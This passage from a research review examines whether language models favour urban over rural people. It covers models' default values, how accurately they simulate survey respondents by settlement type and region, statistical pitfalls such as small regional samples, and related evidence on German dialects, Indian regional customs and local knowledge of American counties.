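The study doesn't compare urban and rural people, but its results suggest what such a comparison might find. If the models' advice is more individualist than both city people and villagers in Nigeria, and city people are the more individualist of the two groups, the models must be closer to city people. The skew would equal the gap between the two groups. But Luca and colleagues found that city people are more progressive than rural people only at higher levels of economic development. If individualism follows the same pattern, the gap in Nigeria could be small, and the models could be far from nearly everyone there with hardly any urban skew.

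The sizes of these gaps are uncertain. A survey average and a rating of advice can both be 3 out of 5 without meaning the same thing, and the two rating models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). In most prompts, the user mentioned their country, so the advice wasn't strictly a default answer.

Existing surveys would allow a direct test. Wightman and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other continents with the Afrobarometer and the Latinobarómetro, which survey public opinion in Africa and Latin America. For the United States, the General Social Survey's ten-category place variable is detailed enough for such a test.

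### How often do researchers look at place?

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 211 papers, all available online before December 2024, on how well language models represent or serve different groups of people. Gender and race were the most studied traits. The review discusses both in detail but gives no comparable breakdown for urban and rural people.

Many of the papers couldn't have revealed a rural gap. Sen and colleagues found that 20% reported only overall results, without comparing groups. The share was 30% among papers that judged models to be representative and 10% among those that judged them unrepresentative. For a typical trait, 38% of the papers that studied it didn't list the categories they used. A paper might include "location" without specifying whether that meant a country, a state or a kind of settlement.

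At least 42% of the papers were about people in the United States, and another 36% didn't specify a population. Research on default answers is even rarer. Wightman and colleagues name only one earlier study that examined, as a question in its own right, how closely models' own values match those of different social groups. That study, by Santurkar and colleagues, left out settlement type.

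## Can a model answer as a rural person when told to?

The available evidence doesn't show that models answer less accurately as rural people than as urban people. One small test of an old model suggests they do, but later results from other models favour neither group. There is stronger evidence that when a prompt describes a person, models tend to answer as if the description predicted that person's opinions much better than it does.

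In most persona tests, the prompt describes a real survey respondent. Researchers can then check how often the model's answers match that person's, or whether its answers for a whole group have the same spread as the real ones.

A poor match doesn't show which way the model erred. It might have answered like a city person despite the instruction, or it might have followed a rural stereotype and sounded more pious and more suspicious of foreigners than actual rural people are. Only the city-like answers would suggest that urban values persist despite the persona.

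### A lead for city people in 2024

Zhao and colleagues seem to have been the first to split such results by settlement type. They took 36 questions from the World Values Survey, the first three in each of 12 subject categories, and sorted respondents by continent, urban or rural home, and four levels of education. This gave 48 groups, 46 of which had enough people. For each question, they drew five people's answers from each group.

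They then counted the questions on which the Wasserstein-1 distance between a model's answers and people's was below a threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of their four models, stayed below 0.2 on 75% of the questions and below 0.1 on 33%. At the 0.1 threshold, it did better with urban people than with rural people.

Chance could easily explain this lead. The comparison uses 120 urban and 110 rural answers per question. With samples that small, when people's answers are evenly spread, even a model that drew its answers from the right distribution would typically miss by about 0.05, half the threshold. Each question also counts for 2.8 percentage points, so a few questions just on either side of the 0.1 threshold could produce a visible lead.

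The sample doesn't resemble any real rural population either. Because each group supplies the same number of answers, a sixth of the urban answers come from people in Oceania, and about a quarter of the rural ones come from people with degrees. The design does give the urban and rural samples nearly the same mix of continents and education levels, so those traits can't explain much of the difference. But OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo, so its better results for urban people are weak evidence about current models.

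### Invented people who choose where they live

Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, used the same questions and human answers with three open models, but reversed the normal persona test. They gave each model a set of values, such as being very religious, unhappy and distrustful of other people, and asked it to invent a person who held them. They did this for all 93,312 combinations of ten such traits. The model then played each invented person, picking a continent, an urban or rural home and a level of education from lists before answering the survey questions.

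Greco and colleagues scored each group separately but didn't compare urban groups with rural ones. The table uses their published scores to make that comparison. It shows the urban score minus the rural score for invented people from the same continent with the same level of education, so a positive number means the model matched urban people better. It leaves out Africa, Oceania and the less educated groups because some of those contain only a few invented people.

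| Continent and education | gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, degree | −0.025 | −0.010 | −0.024 |
| Europe, upper or post-secondary | −0.023 | −0.019 | −0.008 |
| North America, degree | 0.015 | −0.012 | −0.001 |
| North America, upper or post-secondary | 0.005 | 0.032 | −0.018 |
| Asia, degree | 0.041 | −0.006 | 0.059 |
| Asia, upper or post-secondary | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
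| South America, degree | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| South America, upper or post-secondary | −0.041 | 0.009 | −0.029 |
| Average | −0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The models match urban people better in 12 of the 24 comparisons and rural people better in the other 12. Each group's real answers come from only five people per question, so by a rough calculation, chance would typically produce differences of 0.02 to 0.03 even if a model matched both groups equally well. All six European comparisons favour rural people, which looks more systematic, but the three models are compared with the same human answers, so an unusual set of European respondents would affect the results for all three.

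The homes the models assigned are more revealing than the scores. Given the same sets of values, gpt-oss-20B made 21% of its people rural, Qwen 26% and Llama 41%. gpt-oss-20B also gave a degree to 93% of its urban people and 55% of its rural ones. Both shares are far above the real American ones, and the 38-percentage-point gap between them is more than twice the real gap.

### Does the profile help at all?

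A model might match urban and rural people equally well because it uses both descriptions equally poorly. Chen and colleagues tested whether models use any description well. They asked four models 10 General Social Survey questions and 16 World Values Survey questions, three of them about immigration. For the World Values Survey questions, the prompt gave each respondent's country, settlement type, education, age group and sex.

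For comparison, they built a simple lookup table from half of the real respondents and tested it on the other half. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table predicts the most common answer among people with the same country, education and age group. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses everyone in the country. The table below shows how often, in percent, each method guessed a person's exact answer when the prompt asked for a single answer.

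| Method | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9 | 24.9 |
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 38.8 |

No model beat the lookup table on either survey, though Haiku roughly tied with it on American attitudes. On the World Values Survey, the models were 14 to 22 percentage points behind. Asking for a probability for each option narrowed the gap for most models, but even the best result was 11 points behind. A logistic regression with all the traits from the prompt did better still on the American questions, at 62.2%.

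Counting only exact matches makes the models look worse than they are. Most of the World Values Survey questions have ten options, and a model that answers 8 for somebody who chose 10 gets no credit. The models' answers were off by an average of 1.83 to 2.05 points, compared with 1.74 for the table. So they were often close, but still no better than the table, which anyone with the survey data could make in a spreadsheet.

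The lookup table also beat the models without using settlement type. Settlement type may still help with prediction, but whatever the models gained from it didn't make up for their other errors. Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for urban and rural respondents. In the American part of the study, they included region in the prompt and listed it among the traits to analyse, but they give no separate result for it.

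A longer description doesn't seem to solve the problem. *SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave models profiles with more than 40 traits from the International Social Survey Programme. One Australian's profile included a home in "the suburbs or outskirts of a big city", the state of South Australia, the number of people in the household and a vote for a party on the left. GPT-4o predicted 38.5% of answers correctly, compared with 22.1% for random guessing. The study didn't include a lookup table, so it's unclear how much of the improvement over random guessing came from the profile and how much from favoring answers that are popular everywhere.

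Wang and colleagues compared accuracy by continent, sex and age, but their main analysis has no urban-rural comparison. Models were generally less accurate for Africans than for Europeans. On social inequality, for example, Llama 3.3 70B correctly guessed 26.4% of Africans' answers and 37.1% of Europeans'. This doesn't establish a rural gap, even though a larger share of Africa's population is rural, because the model may be just as inaccurate for people in Lagos.

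In one of the study's sample answers, Qwen3-32B played a retired Lithuanian engineer and gave several reasons for rating voting as very important. One drew on settlement type: living in a small city made her feel connected to her community. That is plausible, but it's also a stock idea about small places. The explanation also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. When the researchers stopped asking for reasons, the model's accuracy rose slightly, from 35.7% to 36.4%.

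### When a trait explains too much

Over-determination is a model's tendency to treat a trait as more predictive of opinions than it is among real people. Chen and colleagues measured it by comparing how much of the variation in answers a trait explains for people and for models:

share explained = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

The share, which statisticians call eta-squared, is 0 if every group has the same average answer and 1 if you can tell someone's exact answer from their group. The over-determination score is the share in the model's answers minus the share among real people. A positive score means the model relies on the trait too much.

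In the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are 1.5% among people and up to 67% in the models' answers. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Sonnet exaggerated the link to politics more than Haiku.

The extreme cases are more convincing than the typical ones. Small samples inflate this measure, and the models answered for only about 100 people per question, while the human figures come from the full survey. If 100 people fall into seven political groups, politics will appear to explain about 6% of the variation by chance. Chance can't account for a figure of 67%, but it could account for much of the median exaggeration on the American questions, which was only 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Comparisons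 by country need even more care, because about 91 people per question had to cover 63 countries.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps between groups. Sonnet's gap between the highest and lowest group was typically 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Small samples also exaggerate these gaps, but hardly enough to explain the worst example, a question about whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Sonnet's answers to it differed by 74 percentage points between education levels, while real respondents' answers differed by less than 5.

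They don't give those figures for settlement type. In Pew's 2018 survey, whether people lived in an urban or rural community explained about 6% of the variation in Americans' views on whether newcomers strengthen society, so a model could greatly exaggerate the urban-rural difference.

### How a model can caricature and flatten the same people

Researchers often complain of the opposite fault, that models flatten groups by giving less varied answers than real people do. A model can have both faults at once, making rural people too different from urban people and too similar to each other.

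Suppose equal numbers of urban and rural people rate immigration from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The table compares their answers with those of two imaginary models. Each list shows the percentage of a group that chose each rating, in order from 1 to 5.

| | Urban answers | Rural answers | Gap between averages | Variance within each group | Share explained by settlement type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
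| Real people | 10, 20, 20, 30, 20 | 20, 30, 20, 20, 10 | 0.6 | 1.61 | 5% |
| Model that flattens | 0, 0, 70, 30, 0 | 0, 30, 70, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Model that flattens and exaggerates | 0, 0, 10, 80, 10 | 10, 80, 10, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 83% |

Among real rural respondents, 30% choose 4 or 5, but neither model ever does when told to answer as a rural person. The model in the last row also produces an urban-rural gap more than three times as wide as the real one.

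The middle row shows a weakness in the measure of over-determination, which can be high because of flattening alone. The model in that row has exactly the right gap between urban and rural people, but settlement type explains six times as much of the variation as it should because the people within each group hardly differ. Researchers need to report the gap between groups and the variation within them separately to tell flattening apart from an exaggerated gap.

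Combining the groups can also hide the errors. For the model that flattens and exaggerates, the Wasserstein-1 distance from real people is 0.225 in each group, but only 0.075 when urban and rural answers are pooled. The model makes urban people too positive and rural people too negative, so much of the error cancels out. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in real models. When asked for probabilities, most models came fairly close to the overall distribution of answers but exaggerated the differences between groups.

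Huang and Lee found that some models flatten the variety in people's answers more than others. In their study of vaccine attitudes, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had only about a quarter of the variance of people's answers. It predicted that all 340 respondents would agree that vaccines are safe, but only 70% did. Some loss of variance is normal in this kind of test, because predicting the most likely answer for each person leaves out the unusual ones, but a standard statistical model with the same six traits had 71% to 83% of the real variance.

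On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers instead varied too much, with 1.64 times the real variance. It predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Its average error was 2.7 times as large for Republicans as for Democrats, which suggests that it gave many Republicans a scepticism they didn't express. A model can still flatten the differences within groups when its answers vary too much overall. For example, if it had all Democrats strongly agree and all Republicans strongly disagree, its answers would vary far too much across the whole sample but not at all within each party.

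This could affect rural personas even when the prompt doesn't mention party. Rural Americans are more likely to be Republicans, so a model may infer someone's politics from the word "rural". It could then apply its caricature of Republicans to rural Democrats as well. Huang and Lee couldn't test this because their profiles left out settlement type.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

Researchers can word a persona prompt in many ways without changing its facts. When Chen and colleagues turned a list of traits into a sentence beginning "a person with", about 9% of the two Claude models' answers to the American questions changed. Two studies could therefore describe the same rural respondents to a model and get noticeably different results.

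Huang and Lee tried rewriting their prompt as a formal survey record and moving political party to the start of the profile. They measured agreement with individuals using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and adjusts for agreement by chance. These changes raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven of the gains remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

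The benefit for the overall distribution was less consistent. On confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, the formal prompt worsened Sonnet's distribution but improved those of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the different positions for party, the formal prompt raised Sonnet's kappa by 0.046, but it also raised its Wasserstein distance by 0.036 and slightly increased its squared errors. Kappa can rise when a model spreads its predictions more widely, even if they get no closer to people's answers on average.

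In a follow-up experiment, listing the traits as labelled fields improved both of Sonnet's scores on this question, raising kappa by 0.063 and reducing the distance by 0.090. The formal wording increased the distance by 0.137. A researcher using Sonnet for this question would therefore do better to keep the list and drop the formal wording, but this might not work for other models or questions.

It also might not work for settlement type. Huang and Lee suggest that their changes helped by making party more prominent, and party strongly predicts this attitude. In their sample, 70% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight, compared with 18% of Republicans. Urban and rural people differ much less on most questions. Making "rural" more prominent in a prompt could make a model rely more on a trait that predicts little, which would worsen the caricature.

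## Can a model's fit be measured region by region within a country?

Researchers can measure a model's fit with a few large regions, but most surveys interview too few people in small regions to measure it there. The studies that compare regions mostly test votes, everyday habits or knowledge of local customs rather than values. Most also tell the model where the person lives, so they don't measure its default answers.

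### How a good national match can hide two bad ones

Models match Swedes better than Bulgarians, but a national figure can also hide differences within a country. Suppose a country has two regions with equal populations, and a survey asks whether religion should play a larger part in public life. The table shows the percentage of yes answers from people in each region and from two imaginary models. One model gives its default answers, and the other answers as a person from the region named in the prompt.

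| | North | South | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Model with default answers | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model that knows the region | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Both models match the country as a whole perfectly, but the default answers are 20 percentage points from each region's answers. The model that is told the region swaps the two regions' answers, so it is off by 40 points in each.

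No set of default answers could fit both regions. The north and south are 40 points apart, so by the triangle inequality the model's distances from them must add up to at least 40. If the model answered yes 70% of the time, it would be 10 points from the north and 30 from the south. A developer can change which region the model fits better, but can't make it fit both without information about where the user lives.

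### Why 1,000 people are too few

If a country has 16 regions of equal size, a survey of 1,000 people leaves about 62 for each. When half of a region's respondents agree with a statement, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 62.5) = 0.124

or about 12 percentage points either way. The margin for a difference between two such regions is about 18 points.

Regions rarely have equal populations. Less than 1% of Germans live in Bremen, one of the country's 16 states, so a survey of 1,000 Germans would include about eight people from there. Larger surveys can also have few respondents per region. The eleventh round of the European Social Survey included 1,230 Swedes, an average of about 59 for each of Sweden's 21 counties.

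Clustering makes the margins wider. To save on travel, many face-to-face surveys choose a sample of neighbourhoods and interview several people in each. Neighbours tend to have similar views, so ten people from one village provide less information than ten from all over the region. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of interviews per neighbourhood and *ρ* is the correlation between neighbours' answers. With ten interviews per neighbourhood and a correlation of 0.05, the variance rises by 45% and the 12-point margin grows to 15. The region's whole result would then come from about six neighbourhoods.

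Sampling error also makes a model look worse than it is. Suppose opinion is evenly split in all 16 regions and a model matches every one exactly. The model would still appear to be off by 5 points per region on average, and typically by about 13 points in the region where it seems to fit worst. A researcher who reported only that region would mistake sampling error for a poor fit.

The same 62 people answer every question, so averaging over many questions reduces this noise less than it would if each question had its own sample. If those people happen to be unusually religious, their answers on abortion, divorce and obedience will be unusual too.

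### Pooling surveys and merging regions

A survey would need about 6,100 people to get the margin of error down to 5 points in each of 16 equal regions. Few surveys are that large, so researchers combine the data they have.

| Method | People per region | Margin of error in points |
|---|---|---|
| One survey, 16 regions | 62 | 12 |
| Four surveys, 16 regions | 250 | 6 |
| One survey, four merged regions | 250 | 6 |
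| Four surveys, four merged regions | 1,000 | 3 |

Pooling surveys assumes that opinions and questions stay about the same from one survey to the next. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) reanalyses a well-known American example, in which political scientists combined five national polls on same-sex marriage, all from 2004, that they had coded consistently.

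Pooling survey waves assumes that opinion stays stable between them, and that assumption can fail badly. *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, 2024) uses a German election survey that asks people to name the country's most important problem. The share who named something related to health policy rose from 1% in November 2019 to 59.5% in spring 2020, after the pandemic began, so an average of the two would describe neither period. The survey also uses a panel, which interviews many of the same people in each wave, so pooling the waves adds answers without adding many new people.

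Merging regions assumes that the places are alike. Combining Hamburg with Schleswig-Holstein, for instance, would group a city of nearly two million people with the farmland to its north. A model could then match the merged region but neither of its parts, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

### Estimating a region from similar people elsewhere

Multilevel regression with poststratification, or MRP, is now the standard way to estimate opinion in small regions from a national survey. Gelman and Little developed the method in 1997, and Park and colleagues used it in 2004 to estimate opinion in American states from national polls (Kim 2026, *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*).

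It begins with a regression that predicts each person's answer from traits such as age and education, and from their region:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + age effect + education effect + region effect

Here *p* is the probability that someone agrees. Because the regression uses the whole national sample, the estimate for a region with only three young graduates can also use data from young graduates elsewhere.

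The regression also pulls each region's effect towards the average, and it does so more strongly for regions with fewer respondents. A simplified version shows how this partial pooling works:

regional estimate = *w* × regional result + (1 − *w*) × national result

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *σ*² / *τ*²)

*n* is the number of respondents in the region, *σ*² is the variance of individual answers (0.25 when opinion is evenly split), and *τ* is how much regions typically differ from the national figure. Suppose 70% of a region's 62 respondents agree, compared with 50% nationally. If regions typically differ from the national figure by 10 points, *w* is 0.71 and the estimate is 64%. If they typically differ by only 5 points, *w* is 0.38 and the estimate is 58%, because the 70% is more likely to be due to chance.

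Poststratification then weights the predictions by census counts. If the regression predicts that 70% of a region's graduates and 50% of its other adults agree, and the census shows that 30% of adults there are graduates, the regional estimate is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56%. The weights stay the same even if half of the region's respondents were graduates.

The regression above assumes that education affects opinion the same way in every region, unless the researcher adds terms that let the effect vary. The weighting assumes that people who took the survey think like people of the same type who didn't. The method also needs traits that predict opinion well. Kim cites a study of 89 issues in which the method's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample.

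The census data can also lack detail. To weight by age and education together, researchers need to know how many older graduates live in a region, but many census offices publish only separate totals for each trait. If 30% of adults are graduates and 40% are over 60, older graduates could be anywhere from none to 30% of the adult population. Researchers usually make further assumptions to estimate the missing number. In *Bounding MrP*, Marbach (2026) instead calculates the lowest and highest regional estimates that fit the published totals. In two well-known applications, the resulting ranges were narrow enough to be useful.

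Partial pooling can reduce the number of people a survey needs. Kim tested it on Korean media use in 14 groups defined by age and sex. With 100 respondents, it was as accurate as simple group averages were with about 400. But its uncertainty intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, and this got worse as the sample grew. The groups also weren't regions, so the test didn't involve any weighting by regional census counts.

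Partial pooling can make a language model appear to fit a region better than it does. In the example above, a model that agrees 50% of the time is 20 points from the region's raw result but only 14 or 8 points from the pooled estimate. If the region really is unusual, the smaller gap understates the misfit. This favors any model close to the national average, so researchers should check whether their conclusions hold with less pooling.

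Using language models to fill in missing regions would make a study of a model's fit circular, because the human benchmark would contain model answers. In Kim's planned comparisons, simulated respondents never reliably beat partial pooling. In a later exploratory analysis, adding their answers to the regression as a predictor improved estimates for groups with no real respondents, which could help a pollster.

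### Eastern and western Germany

The best-studied regional divide outside the United States is between eastern and western Germany. Comparing them requires only two groups, which avoids much of the sampling problem. *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could predict how 1,905 people had voted in the 2017 federal election. Each prompt, written in German, gave facts about one person, including age, income, party attachment, views on immigration and whether they lived in the east or the west.

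The model named the correct party for 46% of them. Living in the east also made it more likely to predict a vote for the Left or the far-right AfD. In a regression on people's actual votes, living in the east had no significant effect on support for either party once the other facts were included.

The AfD was stronger in the east, where it won about 22% of the vote in 2017, compared with 11% in the west. But the prompts already gave each person's party attachment and view of immigration, and GPT-3.5 seems to have added the effect of region on top of these, counting it twice. Living in the east may still have had a modest effect that the survey was too small to detect.

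Ma and colleagues asked models to name Germany's most important problem as a person with stated traits would. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), to measure how strongly each trait was related to the answers. The table shows the results for Llama 2 and for real people in November 2019.

| Trait | Real people | Model told all six traits | Model told only this trait |
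|---|---|---|---|
| East or west | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Party | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Education | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Region had one of the weakest relationships with people's answers, but by far the strongest with the model's when the prompt gave only one trait, so the model's answers were over-determined by region. The last column may be the most relevant to ordinary use, since someone who tells a chatbot that they live in Leipzig is unlikely to add their party and school qualifications.

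There is much less evidence that the models fit one half of the country better. Ma and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Llama 2's distance was 0.300 from easterners and 0.285 from westerners, while Mixtral, another model, was slightly closer to easterners (0.294) than to westerners (0.299). Llama 2 also fitted the east slightly worse on average over ten waves, but this could partly be noise if the eastern sample was smaller. Llama 2's distance from Germans as a whole, 0.287, is about 19 times the 0.015 difference between its distances from easterners and westerners.

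The evidence covering all 16 German states is about votes. *Matching-LLM* (2024) describes a forecast of the February 2025 election based on 3,965 survey profiles, with corrections calculated from the 2017 and 2021 results. The forecast was right about the largest party in 14 states, only one more than a simple rule that gave the five eastern states outside Berlin to the AfD and the rest to the Christian Democrats would have got right.

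### A prediction made before the survey

The comparison of default answers across the four American census regions found gaps of about 0.01 or less for text-davinci-003. Researchers don't seem to have published similar comparisons for individual states. The best recent American evidence is much more local and uses persona prompting.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, studied Baltimore City and the separate Baltimore County. They simulated each of 1,271 people from a 2025 survey by giving GPT-4.1 the person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. They then asked the model 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. They registered its predictions in July 2026, before interviews for that survey began, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

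For each question, Bafna and colleagues compared the predicted difference between city and county residents with the difference among the 1,161 people who later took part. They left out one question, about cycling, because every simulated respondent gave the same answer. On the other 21, the predicted and observed differences had a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that both put the questions in the same order. The model predicted the direction of the difference correctly for 86% of the questions.

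When Bafna and colleagues split the real respondents into two random halves, the differences in one half had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those in the other. The model's correlation with a half was 0.82, so it would be hard for a model to do much better with this sample. Other regional studies could use the same check to separate a model's errors from sampling noise.

The model was worse at predicting the size of the differences. When the researchers ignored direction and ranked the questions by size alone, the correlation fell to 0.48. The model predicted almost no difference in how long city and county residents kept their windows open, but the real difference was 0.41 standard deviations.

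The model's overall answers could also be far off. In its simulation, 85% of respondents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real respondents. It predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about Homeland, a Baltimore neighbourhood, but 56% said they knew nothing about it. A model can therefore predict which of two places will score higher and still get the scores in both badly wrong.

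These results don't reveal much about values. Most of the questions were about travel, housing and the neighbourhood, and conservatives and liberals barely differed on them. The prompts also contained so many earlier answers that the model may have inferred the local differences from those rather than from any knowledge of Baltimore. Both places are in the same metropolitan area, so the comparison doesn't test city against countryside.

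### Regional customs in India

A model might also treat one region's way of life as the national norm. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested this for everyday customs in northern, southern, eastern, western and central India. They asked 25 people, five from each region, questions such as what gift new parents usually receive. If at least four of the five gave the same answer, they counted it as correct for that region. The correct answer for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west.

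All five regions had such an answer for 132 questions, and they all agreed on 52 (39%). Eight models then answered the questions with the region named. Only 13% to 21% of their answers were fully correct, with small differences between regions. Strict scoring partly explains this low figure. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 contained the right idea but added too much other material.

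In the test closest to measuring default answers, the models answered 79 questions by choosing among customs from different parts of India, without being told which region each custom came from. If they had no preference, each region's customs would have made up about 20% of their choices. Central India's made up 25% to 29% and northern India's 22% to 26%, while eastern and western India's mostly made up less than 18%. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the dominance of Hindi online and in films could be responsible, but they didn't test this.

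India's regions have different populations, so equal shares aren't the only reasonable benchmark. A model that chose the country's most common custom would also favour some regions over others.

Five people is also a very small sample. If 60% of a region's people follow a custom, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four of five random people will name it, and it would then count as the region's only correct answer. The participants came from an online research platform, so they may be more urban and more fluent in English than their neighbours. Even with better samples, this would test knowledge of customs rather than agreement with people's values.

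*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) covers all 34 of China's provincial-level regions and uses data on their economic output, incomes and internet access. But it looks at stereotypes and decisions about people from each region, not at whether models share the residents' views. Researchers don't seem to have published comparable studies of values for the regions of Brazil, Italy or Nigeria.

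### Does dialect change the answer or the judgement of the speaker?

Users can reveal their region by writing in a regional dialect. More than 40% of Germans speak one, and a message in Bavarian is a strong clue to where its writer grew up. A model could respond with answers closer to Bavarian opinion, or it could make assumptions about the writer. Recent research is almost entirely about the assumptions.

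Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects and made a standard German version of each. They showed ten models both versions as the work of two different writers and asked them to match each adjective on a list to one of the writers. They also asked the models to make decisions, such as which writer should apply for which job.

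For the decisions, a score of 1 means that a model always followed the stereotype, 0 that it showed no preference, and −1 that it always did the opposite. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on education, so in more than 95% of cases it gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education. It scored 0.78 on housing, recommending the rural home to the dialect writer in 89% of cases.

When Bui and colleagues replaced the dialect passage with standard German full of random errors, the negative associations were generally weaker, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't fully explain them. Larger models usually showed more bias than smaller ones from the same family. Telling a model that a writer used a dialect, without showing any, usually produced more bias than the dialect itself. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found the same effect with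 Straattaal, a Dutch street variety that people associate with migration rather than region.

The scores probably exaggerate how strongly the models hold these associations, because the models had to choose between two writers. German dialect speakers do live disproportionately outside cities. A model that gave a 55% probability to the dialect writer being the more rural one, and always chose the likelier option, would score 1. Showing the models both texts at once may also inflate the scores. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found larger differences when models rated tweets in African-American and Standard American English together than separately. When a person writes to a chatbot in Bavarian, the chatbot isn't normally comparing them with someone who writes in standard German.

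Some models also remove regional language. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025), people and models corrected the grammar of a note containing Pittsburgh words such as "yinz" (plural "you"). People kept the local words 76% of the time, Llama 3 kept them 6% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 never kept them. Three other models kept them at least 70% of the time. Removing these words makes the writer sound less like someone from Pittsburgh, though it doesn't express a view about religion or immigration.

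None of these experiments shows whether a Bavarian gets different answers to questions about values. To find out, researchers could ask a model the same survey questions in Bavarian and in standard German. They would need dialect speakers to translate the questions, because models write poor Bavarian. In *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026), 70% of a sample of questions that models were supposed to write in Bavarian were in standard German.

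Researchers would also have to check that the model understood the questions. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (2025) reports that most open models did much worse with regional French idioms than with standard ones. A different answer to a question in dialect might therefore only mean that the model misread it. Asking the same questions in standard German with random errors would help separate the effect of dialect from that of unusual spelling.

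If the answers still changed, researchers could compare the shift with the real difference between Bavarians and other Germans. The shift could be in the right direction but several times too large, as it was when Llama 2 responded to "east" and "west".

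## Do models describe and judge cities more favourably than small places?

Besides matching city residents' survey answers more closely, a model could favour cities by knowing more about them than about small places, or by rating cities and their residents more highly. There is fairly good evidence that models know more about big cities than small ones, though much of it comes from older models. Models' ratings of places and their residents seem to depend more on wealth than on whether the place is urban.

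### What models know about American counties

*LOCALBENCH* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) tested 13 models with 14,782 questions about 526 American counties. About two-fifths of the questions are based on official statistics, such as a county's median household income or the share of its cropland that farmers fertilise. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the rest from local news articles and Reddit discussions. One of these might ask which fungus linked to bird droppings had worried people in Honolulu.

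Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 52.5% of the non-numerical questions correctly but only 12.8% of the numerical ones. The numerical score is low partly because an answer had to be within 2% of the true value. If a county's median income were $50,000, an answer of $51,500 would be marked wrong. Many lifelong residents would probably do no better. With web search, Gemini's non-numerical score rose to 56.8%, but GPT-4.1's fell from 47.0% to 35.6%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

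For the questions on official statistics, Gao and colleagues chose 60 urban, 60 suburban and 60 rural counties, using a federal code for how urban a county is. Under that code, their "suburban" counties are outside metropolitan areas, and most real suburbs count as urban. Of the other questions, 55% are about urban counties and 20% are about rural ones. The researchers compare scores between models rather than between types of county, so their results show that models do poorly on questions about counties in general, but they don't show that models do worse on rural ones.

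*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compared urban and rural places using more than 12,000 questions. On questions from local news, models did much better for urban areas than for rural ones, and their answers about rural areas had less depth. On questions from social media, they did worse for urban areas.

Gao and Thebault-Spieker's explanation is that models have too little text about rural places, which they call a "poverty of data". Models have plenty of text about cities but handle the slang and complicated conversations of densely populated areas poorly, which they call a "poverty of precision". The poor quality of Wikipedia's articles on rural counties fits the first half of this explanation.

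The urban penalty could also arise because the city questions are harder. People on a forum for a city of a million might discuss one stall in one market, while people on a small county's forum might discuss its only hospital. A model could score worse on the city even if it could correctly state far more facts about the city than about the county. Asking long-time residents the same questions would show whether the city questions are harder for people too.

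Models also did better on concrete, physical questions than on questions about a community's culture and relationships. Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025), in *A Turing Test for "Localness"*, found something similar when people judged how local writing seemed. Participants often felt that models' answers came from research rather than living in a place.

### Wages, employers and commutes

*Big City Bias* (Campanella and van der Goot, 2024), an early study of jobs, found a clear advantage for large cities. It asked five models to estimate figures that a job site might need for 384 American metropolitan areas: salaries for nurses, software engineers and warehouse workers, the number of people particular companies employed there, and driving times between pairs of places.

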